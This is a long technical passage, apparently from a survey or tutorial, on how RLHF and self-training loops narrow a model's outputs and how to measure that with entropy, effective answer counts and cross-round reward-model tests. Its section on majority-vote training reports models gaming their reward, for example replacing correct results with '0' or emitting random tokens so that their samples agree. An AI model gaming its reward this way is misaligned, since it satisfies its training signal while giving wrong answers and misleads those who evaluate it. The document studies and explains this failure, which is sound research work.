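Unlimited labels would correct the error. The policy never gives B a probability of exactly zero, so some pairs would eventually compare A with B, and the best fit to all the labels puts B two points ahead. The reward model is therefore only self-consistent, not performatively stable. With 1,000 pairs per round, however, the developers would wait eleven rounds on average for one comparison of A with B.

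The effect of that one label depends on how they train the reward model. If each response had its own score and training continued until the loss stopped falling, one label in favour of B would raise B's score without limit, since no other label would counteract it. A single short pass over 1,000 pairs might hardly change B's score. The labeller also has a 12% chance of choosing A, which would strengthen the error.

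Chance differences in a finite set of labels can narrow the policy further, even when the labels contain no information about quality. Suppose two paraphrases of A are equally good and equally common. About 500 of the 1,000 pairs would compare them, and chance would typically put one about 0.09 points ahead in the fitted scores. At a β of 0.1, that lead makes one paraphrase 2.4 times as probable as the other.

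The example also assumes that retraining starts from the previous scores. Wolf and colleagues instead start their reward model from a checkpoint with a randomly initialised prediction head, the final layer that turns the network's internal features into a score. If such a reward model were trained only on a collapsed policy's pairs, the gap between its scores for A and B would be essentially arbitrary, and the next policy might switch to B by luck. If the developers kept the old comparisons from other prompts, the new head would probably relearn the same error.

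Weight decay, a common method that penalises large weights, could also break the loop, because even weak decay would gradually reduce a lead that no labels support. If all three scores halved, A's lead would be half a point, and the next 1,000 pairs would include about 13 comparisons of A with B, probably enough to expose the error. But a reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so labels on other prompts may keep the scores from shrinking. The example holds only if decay is too weak to flatten the scores.

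The assumption most likely to fail is that nothing learned from other prompts changes these three scores. The error came from other prompts, so a correction could too. If the policy still gives varied responses to people with everyday problems, labellers will sometimes reject a needless referral, and the reward model may then score the referral lower for the quarrel with the flatmate. The error is much harder to remove once the policy also recommends a therapist on those other prompts.

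## Measuring diversity and testing the reward model on other outputs

Once the training loop has settled, developers need to know how narrow the policy's outputs have become and how well the reward model scores responses the policy no longer gives. Narrowness is easier to check because it requires only samples from the policy, whereas testing the reward model requires new human labels.

A steady accuracy score cannot replace either check. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) relays a case from another researcher's study of AI agents, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. This is second-hand evidence from a single system, but it fits the arithmetic of the flatmate example.

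### Estimating the policy's entropy

To estimate the entropy of a policy's responses to a prompt x, developers sample M responses and average their negative log-probabilities:

H ≈ −(1/M) · Σ log π(y_i|x)

A language model writes one token at a time, so log π(y|x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. The entropy estimate is right on average, but it is usually too low for a small sample, which tends to miss rare responses that contribute a lot of entropy. In the flatmate example, the trained policy's true entropy is about 0.0005 nats. A sample of 50 responses would almost certainly contain only the therapist answer, giving an estimate of 0.00005 nats.

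*Token-level entropy* is less noisy. The policy assigns a probability p(v) to every token v in its vocabulary at each position, and the entropy there is −Σ p(v) log p(v). Summing the entropies along each response and averaging over samples gives the same total on average, and it accounts for tokens that the policy could have chosen but did not. The drawback is the memory needed to store the whole distribution at every position. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses the full calculation for short responses and the plain log-probability for long ones, where the two per-token figures converge.

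Longer responses usually have more total entropy because they contain more choices. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect. Yang and colleagues call the exponential of the result the *branching factor*, the effective number of next tokens the policy chooses between. A policy can still produce many different responses when its branching factor is close to 1. At 0.1 nats per token the branching factor is about 1.1, but over 200 tokens the entropy adds up to 20 nats, as much as an even choice among almost half a billion responses.

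Length normalisation can also make a policy look narrower than it is. Suppose a policy's answers have 10 nats of entropy spread over 50 tokens, or 0.2 nats per token. If it starts adding the same 50-token disclaimer to every answer, the average halves to 0.1, although the answers vary as much as before. Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor tends to fall over the course of a response, in both base models (those with no fine-tuning) and tuned ones. When they replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again, which suggests that the decline comes from the model conditioning on its own text. A policy that writes longer answers will therefore look narrower on average, so it is best to compare policies at the same token positions and to report mean length alongside total and per-token entropy.

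Sampling temperature also affects measured diversity. A temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore sharpens a 60/30/10 split as the exponent of 2 did in the typicality-bias example, reducing the effective number of choices from 2.5 to 1.8 without any retraining. On science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, Yang and colleagues measured branching factors of 1.31 for the base model Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its tuned version. At a temperature of 1, across a wider set of tasks, base models' branching factors were typically two to five times those of tuned models.

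Developers should therefore compare policies between rounds at a temperature of 1, and repeat the measurement at whatever settings they use to collect labelled pairs, since those settings determine what labellers see. Raising the temperature is not a good way to fix narrow outputs. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked for random character descriptions, it named more than 10% of the characters Astrid. Higher temperatures sharply reduced quality without solving the problem.

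### Grouping samples by meaning

Entropy over whole responses counts two paraphrases as different. A policy could have 20 nats of entropy and still recommend a therapist every time, and a later section describes a collapse that token entropy failed to show. The next step is to sort the samples by meaning, using human readers or another language model, and to calculate the entropy of the groups' shares. Its exponential is the effective number of answers:

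N_eff = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Here p_i is the share of samples in group i. Three answers with shares of 40%, 35% and 25% have an effective number of about 2.95, close to the 3 they would have if they were equally common. With shares of 97%, 2% and 1%, the effective number is about 1.17.

For a loop that learns from comparisons, it is also useful to know the chance that two samples fall into different groups, which is 1 − Σ p_i², where p_i is the share of samples in group i. Out of 1,000 labelled pairs, about 655 would compare answers from different groups in the first case, and about 59 in the second.

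*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading the effective number together with the share of the most common answer. A policy that gives two answers equally often has an effective number of 2. A policy that gives one answer 88% of the time and twelve others 1% each has an effective number of 1.95, but only 22% of its pairs contain different answers, compared with 50% for the even split.

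The effective number also depends on which responses are included and how they are grouped. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the responses, and the effective number of comparisons was 6.23. But 132 of the responses offered several metaphors. Among the responses that gave just one, the effective number was 1.86. Automatic clustering is even less consistent. Three standard algorithms found 22–41, 6–17 and 4–23 clusters per topic in the same kind of data. The effective number is therefore useful mainly for comparing rounds, with the same prompts, sample size and grouping rule each time.

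Other measures of diversity are cheaper because they need no grouping, but each ignores some kind of variety or repetition.

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram diversity | Counts distinct word sequences | Counts the same idea in new words as variety |
| Embedding diversity | Turns each response into a vector and averages the distances between vectors | Can treat opposite views on one topic as similar |
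| Entailment diversity | Uses a classifier to judge whether sentences from two responses contradict or imply each other | Gives little credit for different ideas that are compatible |
| Effective number of answers | Calculates the entropy of groups of similar meaning | Ignores differences within a group |

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that these measures can move in opposite directions. They studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. On story-writing prompts, one fine-tuned model had higher n-gram diversity than the base model (0.80 versus 0.23) but lower embedding diversity (0.20 versus 0.54), meaning that its stories used a richer vocabulary but were more alike. On questions about contested values, the same model's embedding diversity was 78% lower than the base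 model's, but its responses still contradicted one another more than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these contradictions reflected a real range of opinion or incoherence.

They also used the *Vendi Score*, an effective number calculated directly from the similarities between embeddings, without clustering. It equals 1 if all the responses are identical, and the number of responses if none of them are similar. For two responses with similarity s, it is the exponential of the entropy of the shares (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to the same prompt with different ideas typically have a similarity of about 0.7, because they share a topic and a format. Two such responses would have a Vendi Score of about 1.5, so the score can understate the diversity of a policy with two distinct answers.

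### Variety within a prompt and sameness across prompts

Researchers can apply all these measures to many responses to one prompt, or to one response to each of many prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, did both. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, measured the diversity of each set of 16 and averaged the results. They then took the first response to every prompt and measured the diversity of those 500 responses as one set.

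Diversity measured within a prompt can differ greatly from diversity measured across prompts. A policy that always answers arithmetic questions correctly has almost no diversity within a prompt, but plenty across prompts. If a policy gives varied advice on each problem but always opens with the same sympathetic sentence and closes with the same referral, measurements within single prompts could easily miss the repetition.

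Habits that a policy repeats across prompts matter because they prevent data from other prompts from correcting the reward model. General diversity scores may not reveal such a habit, since 500 responses about different problems differ in vocabulary and topic even if every one recommends a therapist. It is more reliable to list suspected habits, such as a referral, a refusal, a stock opening or a bulleted format, and count the responses with each one.

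### How much narrowing researchers have measured

Kirk and colleagues compared a supervised fine-tuned model with a policy trained from it by PPO, both based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The PPO policy's summaries of Reddit posts had much lower n-gram and embedding diversity within a prompt. The drop across prompts was much smaller, and entailment diversity hardly differed within or across prompts. The reward model alone did not explain the drop across prompts. When they used it only to pick the best of 16 samples from the supervised model, n-gram and embedding diversity across prompts were at least as high as the supervised model's.

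Initial tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference in diversity between the models. The researchers suspected this was because the measures were designed for short texts and the PPO policy wrote longer answers, so the result is only weak evidence that no narrowing occurred.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to a prompt was above 0.8. Even responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and two models gave the same motto word for word.

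But responses can be highly similar without repeating the same idea. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues gave only one reference point, the similarity of responses to unrelated prompts, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same prompt, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after accounting for this. Neither paper has a matched set of human responses, which would show how much people's answers to these prompts vary. *Artificial Hivemind* also studied only finished models, so it cannot show how much of the similarity came from preference training.

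Comparisons between training stages are more useful for that, and they often show that much of the loss of diversity happens before any reward training. Yang and colleagues studied an open-source pipeline whose base model had a branching factor of 4.05 on story writing. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 2.35. PPO then reduced it to 2.17, as did *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The stage with the larger effect varies between models, however. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an earlier model family, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the cuts were 14.9% and 25.6% respectively.

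The results for Olmo 3 suggest that the training data affect diversity as much as the method does. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and followed three lines of models from the same base model. The Think line trained on reasoning traces written by two other models. The Instruct line started from Think's supervised model and then trained on answers from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table gives the change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

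| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's supervised stage restored some of the variety that Think's supervised stage had removed, and DPO then removed more of it. Both lines ended with about a third of the base model's diversity. RL-Zero kept 93%, but this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning need not narrow a model, because the RL-Zero models also improved little. They solved between 50% and 61% of problems on a school mathematics test, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. All three lines also used rewards that a program can verify, such as a correct answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about learned reward models.

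Other studies also found that supervised training can cause much of the narrowing. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), a model trained until its loss was almost zero had a token entropy of 0.024, compared with 0.184 for a moderately trained model. The first model was slightly more accurate on a single attempt at mathematics problems but gained less from repeated attempts. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning selects part of the base model's distribution and that later preference training stays within that part.

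Yang and colleagues tested how little intervention is needed to select such a part. A large base model wrote the responses, and a small tuned model supplied a single word whenever the base model was unsure. These words came mostly early in the response and lowered the base model's branching factor. The entropy of a response's first few tokens is therefore worth measuring separately, because a stock opening can reduce the diversity of the rest of the response.

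Evidence on repeated rounds is scarcer and mixed. In the same open-source pipeline, an iterative form of DPO, which collects new preferences on the policy's latest responses, lost less breadth than a single round. Yang and colleagues suggest that the fresh responses exposed the model to neglected possibilities. In contrast, Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO on pairs generated during training lost more diversity than DPO on a fixed dataset. Their experiment used a single prompt and rewarded any correctly formatted answer, so the reward did not favour variety and there were no other prompts to supply it.

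In an iterated loop, the reference policy is usually already narrow. A team that compares only round 1 with round 4 might find no change in diversity and wrongly conclude that the data has been varied throughout. Comparing both rounds with the base model avoids this mistake.

### When low entropy is correct

*Forty Shades of Blue* gives Albert Einstein's birthday as an example of a question with one correct answer, for which the effective number of answers should be 1. Developers should therefore average such prompts separately from open-ended ones. If half the prompts are factual, a collapse from five effective answers to one on the open-ended half would lower the overall average only from 3 to 1.

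Training also reduces diversity by removing errors, which is desirable. Karouzos and colleagues separated this from real narrowing by measuring diversity both over all responses and over only the correct ones. About 83% of the loss remained among correct responses on a test of following formatting instructions, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics and less than 10% on one programming test. A team that saw only the total loss on the programming test would have mistaken what was mostly the removal of errors for real narrowing.

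Even when a policy consistently gives the same answer to a factual question, that answer is worth checking because it may be wrong. On questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, taking the most common of 16 answers made all the models tested less accurate than taking one answer. On open-ended prompts, quality and diversity can also move in opposite directions. The Think and Instruct models lost 63% of their diversity on stories, but a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Narrow outputs are therefore a reason to test the reward model, but they do not by themselves show that the policy is bad.

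### Testing each reward model on every round's responses

To test a reward model on more than its latest training data, developers need to save samples from the reference policy and from the policy after each round. They then have people label new pairs from every source, keep those pairs out of training, and score every round's reward model on all of them. The results form a table with a row for each reward model and a column for each source. Bai and colleagues' accuracies on three generations of responses amount to one row.

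The flatmate example shows what to look for. The responses are again A (see a therapist), B (talk to the flatmate) and C (change the subject). This time, suppose that the first reward model learns from varied pairs and correctly scores them 1, 3 and 0. The round-1 policy then gives B 80% of the time, A 20% and never C. The round-2 policy always gives B. Each new reward model is trained from scratch on only the latest policy's pairs, and weight decay keeps scores at zero when no label moves them.

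The second reward model learns that B is two points better than A, and scores A at −1, B at 1 and C at 0. The third is trained only on copies of B, so it scores everything at 0. The table shows their excess loss in nats, assuming there are enough labels that chance doesn't matter.

| Reward model | Reference policy's pairs | Round-1 policy's pairs | Round-2 policy's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, trained on the reference policy's pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
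| Second, trained on the round-1 policy's pairs | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Third, trained on the round-2 policy's pairs | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0 |

Each reward model fits its own training data perfectly, so the diagonal is all zeros. But the entries to the left of the diagonal grow as the rounds go on. The second reward model ranks C above A, and the third has learned nothing. The second and third fit their data well because it is narrow. A developer can see this from the full rows, which include pairs that the latest policy no longer produces, but not from the diagonal, where all three reward models look perfect.

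Large entries to the right of the diagonal would instead mean that a later policy had found responses that an earlier reward model misjudged, as the policy did with the misspelt summaries. Here those entries are zero because the later policies give no new responses.

The last column is zero for all three reward models, even the one that has learned nothing, so pairs from a fully collapsed policy are useless for testing any reward model. The table therefore needs a further set of *mixed pairs*, each with one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. Mixed pairs also help to show whether the policy itself is any good, which excess loss does not show. The next table compares the loop above with the earlier loop that settled on recommending a therapist.

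| | Loop that settled on A | Loop that settled on B |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss on the policy's own pairs | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Excess loss on the reference policy's pairs | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Excess loss on mixed pairs | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| How often labellers prefer the current policy's response in a mixed pair | 45% | 78% |

The first three rows are almost the same for both loops, and in both the reward model fits only because the outputs are narrow. But the first policy has become slightly worse than the reference policy, while the second has become much better, although its reward model no longer captures what makes its outputs better. A poor score off the diagonal is therefore evidence against the reward model, but it doesn't show whether the policy has improved. The evidence for that is the labellers' choices in mixed pairs.

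The forgetful reward model is still a risk in the second loop. If the developers continued from the current policy, it would probably keep producing B. If they restarted from the reference policy, the third reward model would not score B higher than any other output.

Accuracy is a poor choice for the entries in such a table because some sources produce harder pairs than others. Kirk and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons of Reddit summaries, and it was 75.8% accurate on new Reddit pairs and 71.6% accurate on summaries of news articles. Labellers agreed less about the news summaries, so the reward model may have been as close to the best possible accuracy on them as it was on the Reddit pairs.

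Excess loss avoids this problem, but to calculate it developers must know how divided people are on each pair, which takes several labels per pair. Jiang and colleagues collected 25. If developers treat the observed split as the true one, they overestimate excess loss by about 1/(2n) nats with n labels per pair, or 0.02 nats with 25 labels and 0.1 with five. Five labels would be too few to detect an excess loss such as the 0.10 in the table. Jiang and colleagues also found that reward models matched human ratings less well on responses that divided the annotators, so dropping divided pairs from the test would make a reward model look better than it is.

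One label per pair is enough to estimate the difference between two reward models' excess losses. The lowest possible loss depends only on the pairs, so it is the same for every reward model in a column and cancels when one model's ordinary log loss is subtracted from another's on the same pairs. If the third reward model's loss on the reference policy's pairs is 0.21 nats higher than the first's, the reward model has become worse on those pairs, whatever the lowest possible loss is.

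The reference policy may itself be too narrow to test the reward model well, since supervised fine-tuning can remove a lot of variety. Answers written by people and samples from the base model would widen the range. Other companies' chatbots may add less, if their answers are as similar as *Artificial Hivemind* suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' responses more diverse, so asking the current policy for an unusual answer is another easy way to get test responses.

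### Informative pairs and the variance of rewards

The cross-round table takes a lot of resources to repeat often. Between tests, developers can watch for signs that a loop is running out of useful data by tracking two figures that are easier to measure.

One measure of diversity is the share of informative pairs, which are pairs of responses that differ in some feature the reward model may misjudge. If a fraction p of the responses to a prompt have a suspect feature, such as recommending a therapist, then a fraction 2p(1 − p) of the pairs differ in it. That is half the pairs when p is 50%, 18% when p is 90%, and about 2% when p is 99%. Developers have to calculate this share for each prompt and then average the results. Suppose the policy always recommends a therapist on half the prompts and never on the other half. Pooling the prompts would give a share of 50%, even though no two responses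 to the same prompt differ in this feature.

This works only for errors that somebody has thought of. For other errors, the share of pairs whose responses fall into different meaning groups is a rough guide, although an error such as a wrong dosage may appear in every group.

The other figure is the variance of the reward among responses to the same prompt. Developers sample several responses to each prompt, score them with the current reward model, calculate the variance for each prompt and average over prompts. They should not pool scores from different prompts, because only the differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful. In the flatmate example with the wrong scores of 2, 1 and 0, the variance is 0.67 for the reference policy's responses and about 0.00005 for the trained policy's.

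Low variance also slows the policy's learning. For a policy that chooses from a list of responses, with probabilities given by a softmax over one adjustable number θ_y per response, the slope of the expected reward is

∂E[r] / ∂θ_y = π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward for the prompt. A response therefore has little influence on training if the policy rarely gives it or if its score is close to average. The absolute values of these slopes add up to the average distance of the rewards from r̄, which can never be more than their standard deviation. When the standard deviation is close to zero, so is every slope, and the policy hardly moves even if a much better response exists. With the KL penalty there is an additional pull towards the reference policy, but the reward's contribution is just as weak.

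A loop can therefore stall because the labels no longer correct the reward model and the reward no longer moves the policy. GRPO partly hides this because it divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. Its updates can remain large even when the scores differ by a thousandth of a point, but differences that small may only be noise in the reward model.

Scoring a fixed set of varied responses with the same reward model helps show whether the policy or the reward model is responsible for low variance. If the variance is high on that set, the reward model distinguishes between responses and the policy has become narrow, as in the loop that settled on A. If the variance is low there too, the reward model no longer distinguishes between responses, like the third one in the cross-round table. However, a good reward model should produce low variance when the fixed set contains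 only correct answers to a factual question.

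## Training loops in which agreement rose and quality fell

The clearest recorded cases of a policy narrowing until it satisfies its own training signal come from loops without human labellers. The reward comes from the model's own answers, which researchers then check against an answer key not used in training. These loops are cheap enough to run for hundreds of updates, so researchers can follow a collapse from start to finish. They are also a harsher setting than RLHF, because no person corrects the model.

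### Rewarding the majority answer

If a language model attempts a maths problem many times, its most common answer is right more often than a single attempt is. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, turn this into a reward. Their method samples 32 solutions to a problem, finds the most common final answer, and scores each solution y:

r(y) = 1 if y ends in the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

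The policy takes one reinforcement learning step on these rewards, and the updated policy then votes on the next problems. Nobody checks the winning answer, so a policy that gives the same answer 32 times earns the full reward whether or not that answer is right.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model specialised in mathematics, on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. Peak accuracy was about double the starting level with all three sets. With two of them, voting did about as well as training on the true answers. With the third and hardest, a set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, voting reached about 75% of the accuracy from training on the true answers. Accuracy with voting peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while accuracy with the true answers kept improving slowly.

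When accuracy collapsed, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The responses had become strings of nearly random tokens followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the problem. Because random tokens have very high entropy, a developer who tracked only token entropy would have concluded that the policy was becoming more varied. Grouping the responses by final answer would have revealed the collapse immediately.

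In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward. Performance improved at first and collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model gave the final answer 0 to a question about a sucrose solution and to another about a moment of inertia. In both responses, it reached the correct result in its working and then replaced it with 0. All its samples agreed, so each response earned the full reward. The timing is uncertain because the paper lists each run as 496 updates long and does not explain the higher step number. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had already described answering "0" to every maths problem as a hypothetical way to exploit majority voting.

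Measuring the variety of a model's reasoning can also be misleading. In another of Rahman and colleagues' experiments, which used true answers to only eight maths problems, a Llama model kept more varied reasoning than the Qwen models but improved less on new problems. Much of the working behind its correct answers did not support them. Among responses whose working did support the answer, Llama's reasoning was no more varied than that of the Qwen models.

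### Early gains, and loops that settled without getting worse

Training with majority voting does not always reduce quality. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed stable on maths problems under the same reward that ruined the general-purpose models. In *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), voting raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base on school mathematics from 27.8% to 89.8%, slightly above the 87.3% it reached with true answers. Some of that gain may be due to format, because the model already solved 72.4% of a harder set of problems before training and so probably knew more school mathematics than its first score suggests. On the harder set, voting raised its accuracy to 79.8% and true answers raised it to 82.6%.

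Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, and compared its accuracy with its *majority ratio*, the share of samples that give the most common answer. The ratio rose much faster when the model was trained by majority vote than when it was trained on the true answers. With voting, the ratio soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. By the end, voting had raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, while training on the true answers had raised it to 62.7%. This gap overstates how much worse voting is, because the model that reached 62.7% was tested on problems whose answers it had trained on.

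This loop stopped improving but did not get worse. Shafayat and colleagues saw much the same when they trained and tested on AIME 2024. Their policy's samples came to agree on nearly every problem, yet its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the small number of problems explains this. With only 30, the policy soon gives one consistent answer to each, every sample earns the same reward, and training stops changing the policy. With thousands of fresh problems, training keeps pushing the policy toward agreement, and giving the same answer to every problem eventually becomes the easiest way to achieve it.

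### Why the initial favourite wins

In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) analyse a policy that answers a single problem and has one adjustable number for each possible answer. In their simplest case, an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, which equals the policy's probability of giving that answer.

Suppose the policy gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right one 35% and a third one 25%. Their rewards are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the average over samples is 0.345. The slope formula in the previous section then gives rates of change of 0.022, 0.002 and −0.024 for the adjustable numbers. The wrong answer's lead grows, although it was only five percentage points at the start.

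The lead keeps growing. Let a be the most common answer and b any rival, and let S be the average reward, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. The log-odds of a over b change at the rate

(π_a − π_b) · (π_a + π_b − S)

The first bracket is positive because a is more common than b. The second is also positive, because S is an average of the answers' probabilities and so cannot exceed the largest, π_a. The probability of a therefore grows relative to that of every other answer until a has nearly all of it. Hwang and Hwang prove that this still happens when a weak exploration term pulls the policy towards an even spread. From almost every starting point, the initially most common answer ends up dominant.

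The majority-vote reward follows a more complicated formula, but it also keeps the order of the answers fixed. For b to overtake a, the two would first have to become equally probable. Equally probable answers receive the same reward, so if two answers are ever tied, they have always been tied and will stay tied. Answers that start with different probabilities therefore never become tied, and neither can overtake the other.

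The proof assumes exact average updates, so in practice sampling noise could change which answer wins when two are close. It also covers one problem at a time and predicts that each will keep its own leading answer, which does not explain a policy that answers 0 to everything. A real model uses the same parameters for all problems, so an answer can spread from one problem to another and win even where it never led. When Hwang and Hwang trained a language model on 64 multiple-choice questions, it ended up giving the same letter for most of them, and on some it switched away from the letter it had first settled on.

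### When exploration prevents the collapse

Developers can add *exploration* to the training objective, meaning anything that favours varied answers over a single one. Hwang and Hwang study an exploration term of strength c that pulls the policy towards giving all n answers equally often, and find three regimes.

If c is below 1/n, one answer always comes to dominate. If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), the policy always ends up giving every answer equally often. Between these values, the outcome depends on where the policy starts. With ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. If c is 0.2 and one answer leads nine equally common others, the policy spreads out evenly when the leader starts below about 24%. When the leader starts above that, its share settles at about 76%. Preventing collapse therefore takes the least exploration early in training, before any answer has a large lead.

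The boundaries depend on the reward. With groups of 16 samples, they are about 0.36 and 0.77 for the majority-vote reward, three to four times those for the agreement reward. In this model, raising the sampling temperature changes only how fast the policy collapses.

Suppose a bonus for rare answers gives each sample an extra b · log(1/share), where "share" is the fraction of the group that gave the same answer. In a nearly collapsed group of eight, seven samples agree and one differs. The seven earn 1 + b · log(8/7) each and the odd one earns b · log 8, so the odd one gets the higher reward when b · log 7 is greater than 1, which requires b above 0.51. If developers add the bonus after GRPO divides by the standard deviation instead of before, they need a b two to three times as large.

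To test this, Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed once 95% of its samples gave the same answer. Among the problems that had not nearly collapsed before training, 66% to 79% had collapsed after 200 steps without the bonus. With a bonus of b = 0.6 added before the division, at most 2% had collapsed. The next table shows how accuracy changed.

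| | Before training | Voting alone | Voting with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single sample is right | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 samples is right | – | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| A separate model's pick from 32 samples is right | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples but lost almost all of the gain in single-sample accuracy. When a separate model chose among the samples, the untrained policy did best, so both kinds of training had removed something that such a model could have used. The test is small, and the researchers chose problems that are hard to solve by voting.

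Exploration of this kind cannot correct a wrong majority, because it treats all answers alike and so leaves their order unchanged. Correcting it requires a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as a verifier or a human label.

### Self-rewarding models and the vanishing gradient

Instead of using a vote, a *self-rewarding* model writes several responses to a prompt, scores them itself, and trains by DPO with the highest-scoring response as "chosen" and the lowest-scoring as "rejected". *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training signal fades as the two responses become more alike.

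The gradient of the DPO loss on one pair shows why:

−β · (1 − σ(m)) · (∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x))

Here y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected one, and β is the strength of DPO's own KL penalty. The margin m measures how much more the policy favours the chosen response than the reference policy does. σ is the logistic function, so the middle factor lies between 0 and 1. The last factor is the difference between two directions of change, one for each response. If the responses are nearly the same, any change that makes one more probable also makes the other more probable, so the difference is close to zero.

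Wang and colleagues prove that the size of this difference is at most C times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. C can depend on the pair, so the gradient is guaranteed to vanish only if C stays bounded as the responses converge. That is plausible for a smooth network, but it is an extra assumption.

GPT-4o-mini, an outside model, scored the chosen and rejected responses from four rounds of self-rewarding training with Llama 3.1-8B. The gap between their scores shrank ninefold over the four rounds, and the internal representations of the two also became more similar.

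However, quality did not fall. The next table gives the policy's win rate against a version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, and its score on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts. A language model judged both.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 6.0% | 6.3 |
| Round 1 | 11.0% | 6.7 |
| Round 2 | 15.7% | 7.7 |
| Round 3 | 17.1% | 9.4 |
| Round 4 | 19.7% | 8.8 |

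The gains on AlpacaEval shrank in the later rounds, as expected if the signal was fading, and the dip on Arena-Hard is within the margin of error. The gap between the best and worst responses' scores could also have narrowed because the policy was getting better, if training improved the worst responses faster than the best.

Their remedy keeps the chosen and rejected responses from becoming too similar. The rejected response comes from the original model whenever that model's worst response scores below the current policy's worst. The chosen response can come from a temporary model trained one step ahead. Two rounds with both changes reached a win rate of 29.4%, using about as much computation as the four ordinary rounds. Four rounds with only the first change reached 29.1%, so the original model's responses account for most of the improvement. The length-adjusted win rate also rose, from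 19.9% to 27.9%, so longer answers do not explain the improvement.

These experiments are more relevant to RLHF than majority voting is. The chosen and rejected responses converge because both come from the same policy, so they would also converge if people did the judging. Human labellers would then be choosing between near-duplicates, and the policy would learn little from DPO however carefully they chose. Human labels would still remove one weakness, which is that the model being trained is also the judge. When Wang and colleagues used a separate 13-billion-parameter judge for scoring, both the ordinary method and their own improved.

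### Retraining on preferred outputs

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop in which the preferences stay fixed. A generative model produces K outputs, someone picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. The probability of picking an output with reward r(x) is proportional to exp(r(x)), which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. Something like this loop already happens with image generators. Users choose one picture from four, and some public datasets consist of the chosen pictures.

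When K is very large, one round multiplies the probability of each output by exp(r(x)) and rescales. After t rounds the factor is exp(t · r(x)), and the resulting distribution is the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of imitation therefore have the same effect as one round of policy training with β = 0.1.

The flatmate example used the same β, so its three responses can show how the loop reaches that outcome. Suppose a reward model picks among them using scores of 2, 1 and 0, while their true utilities are 1, 3 and 0.

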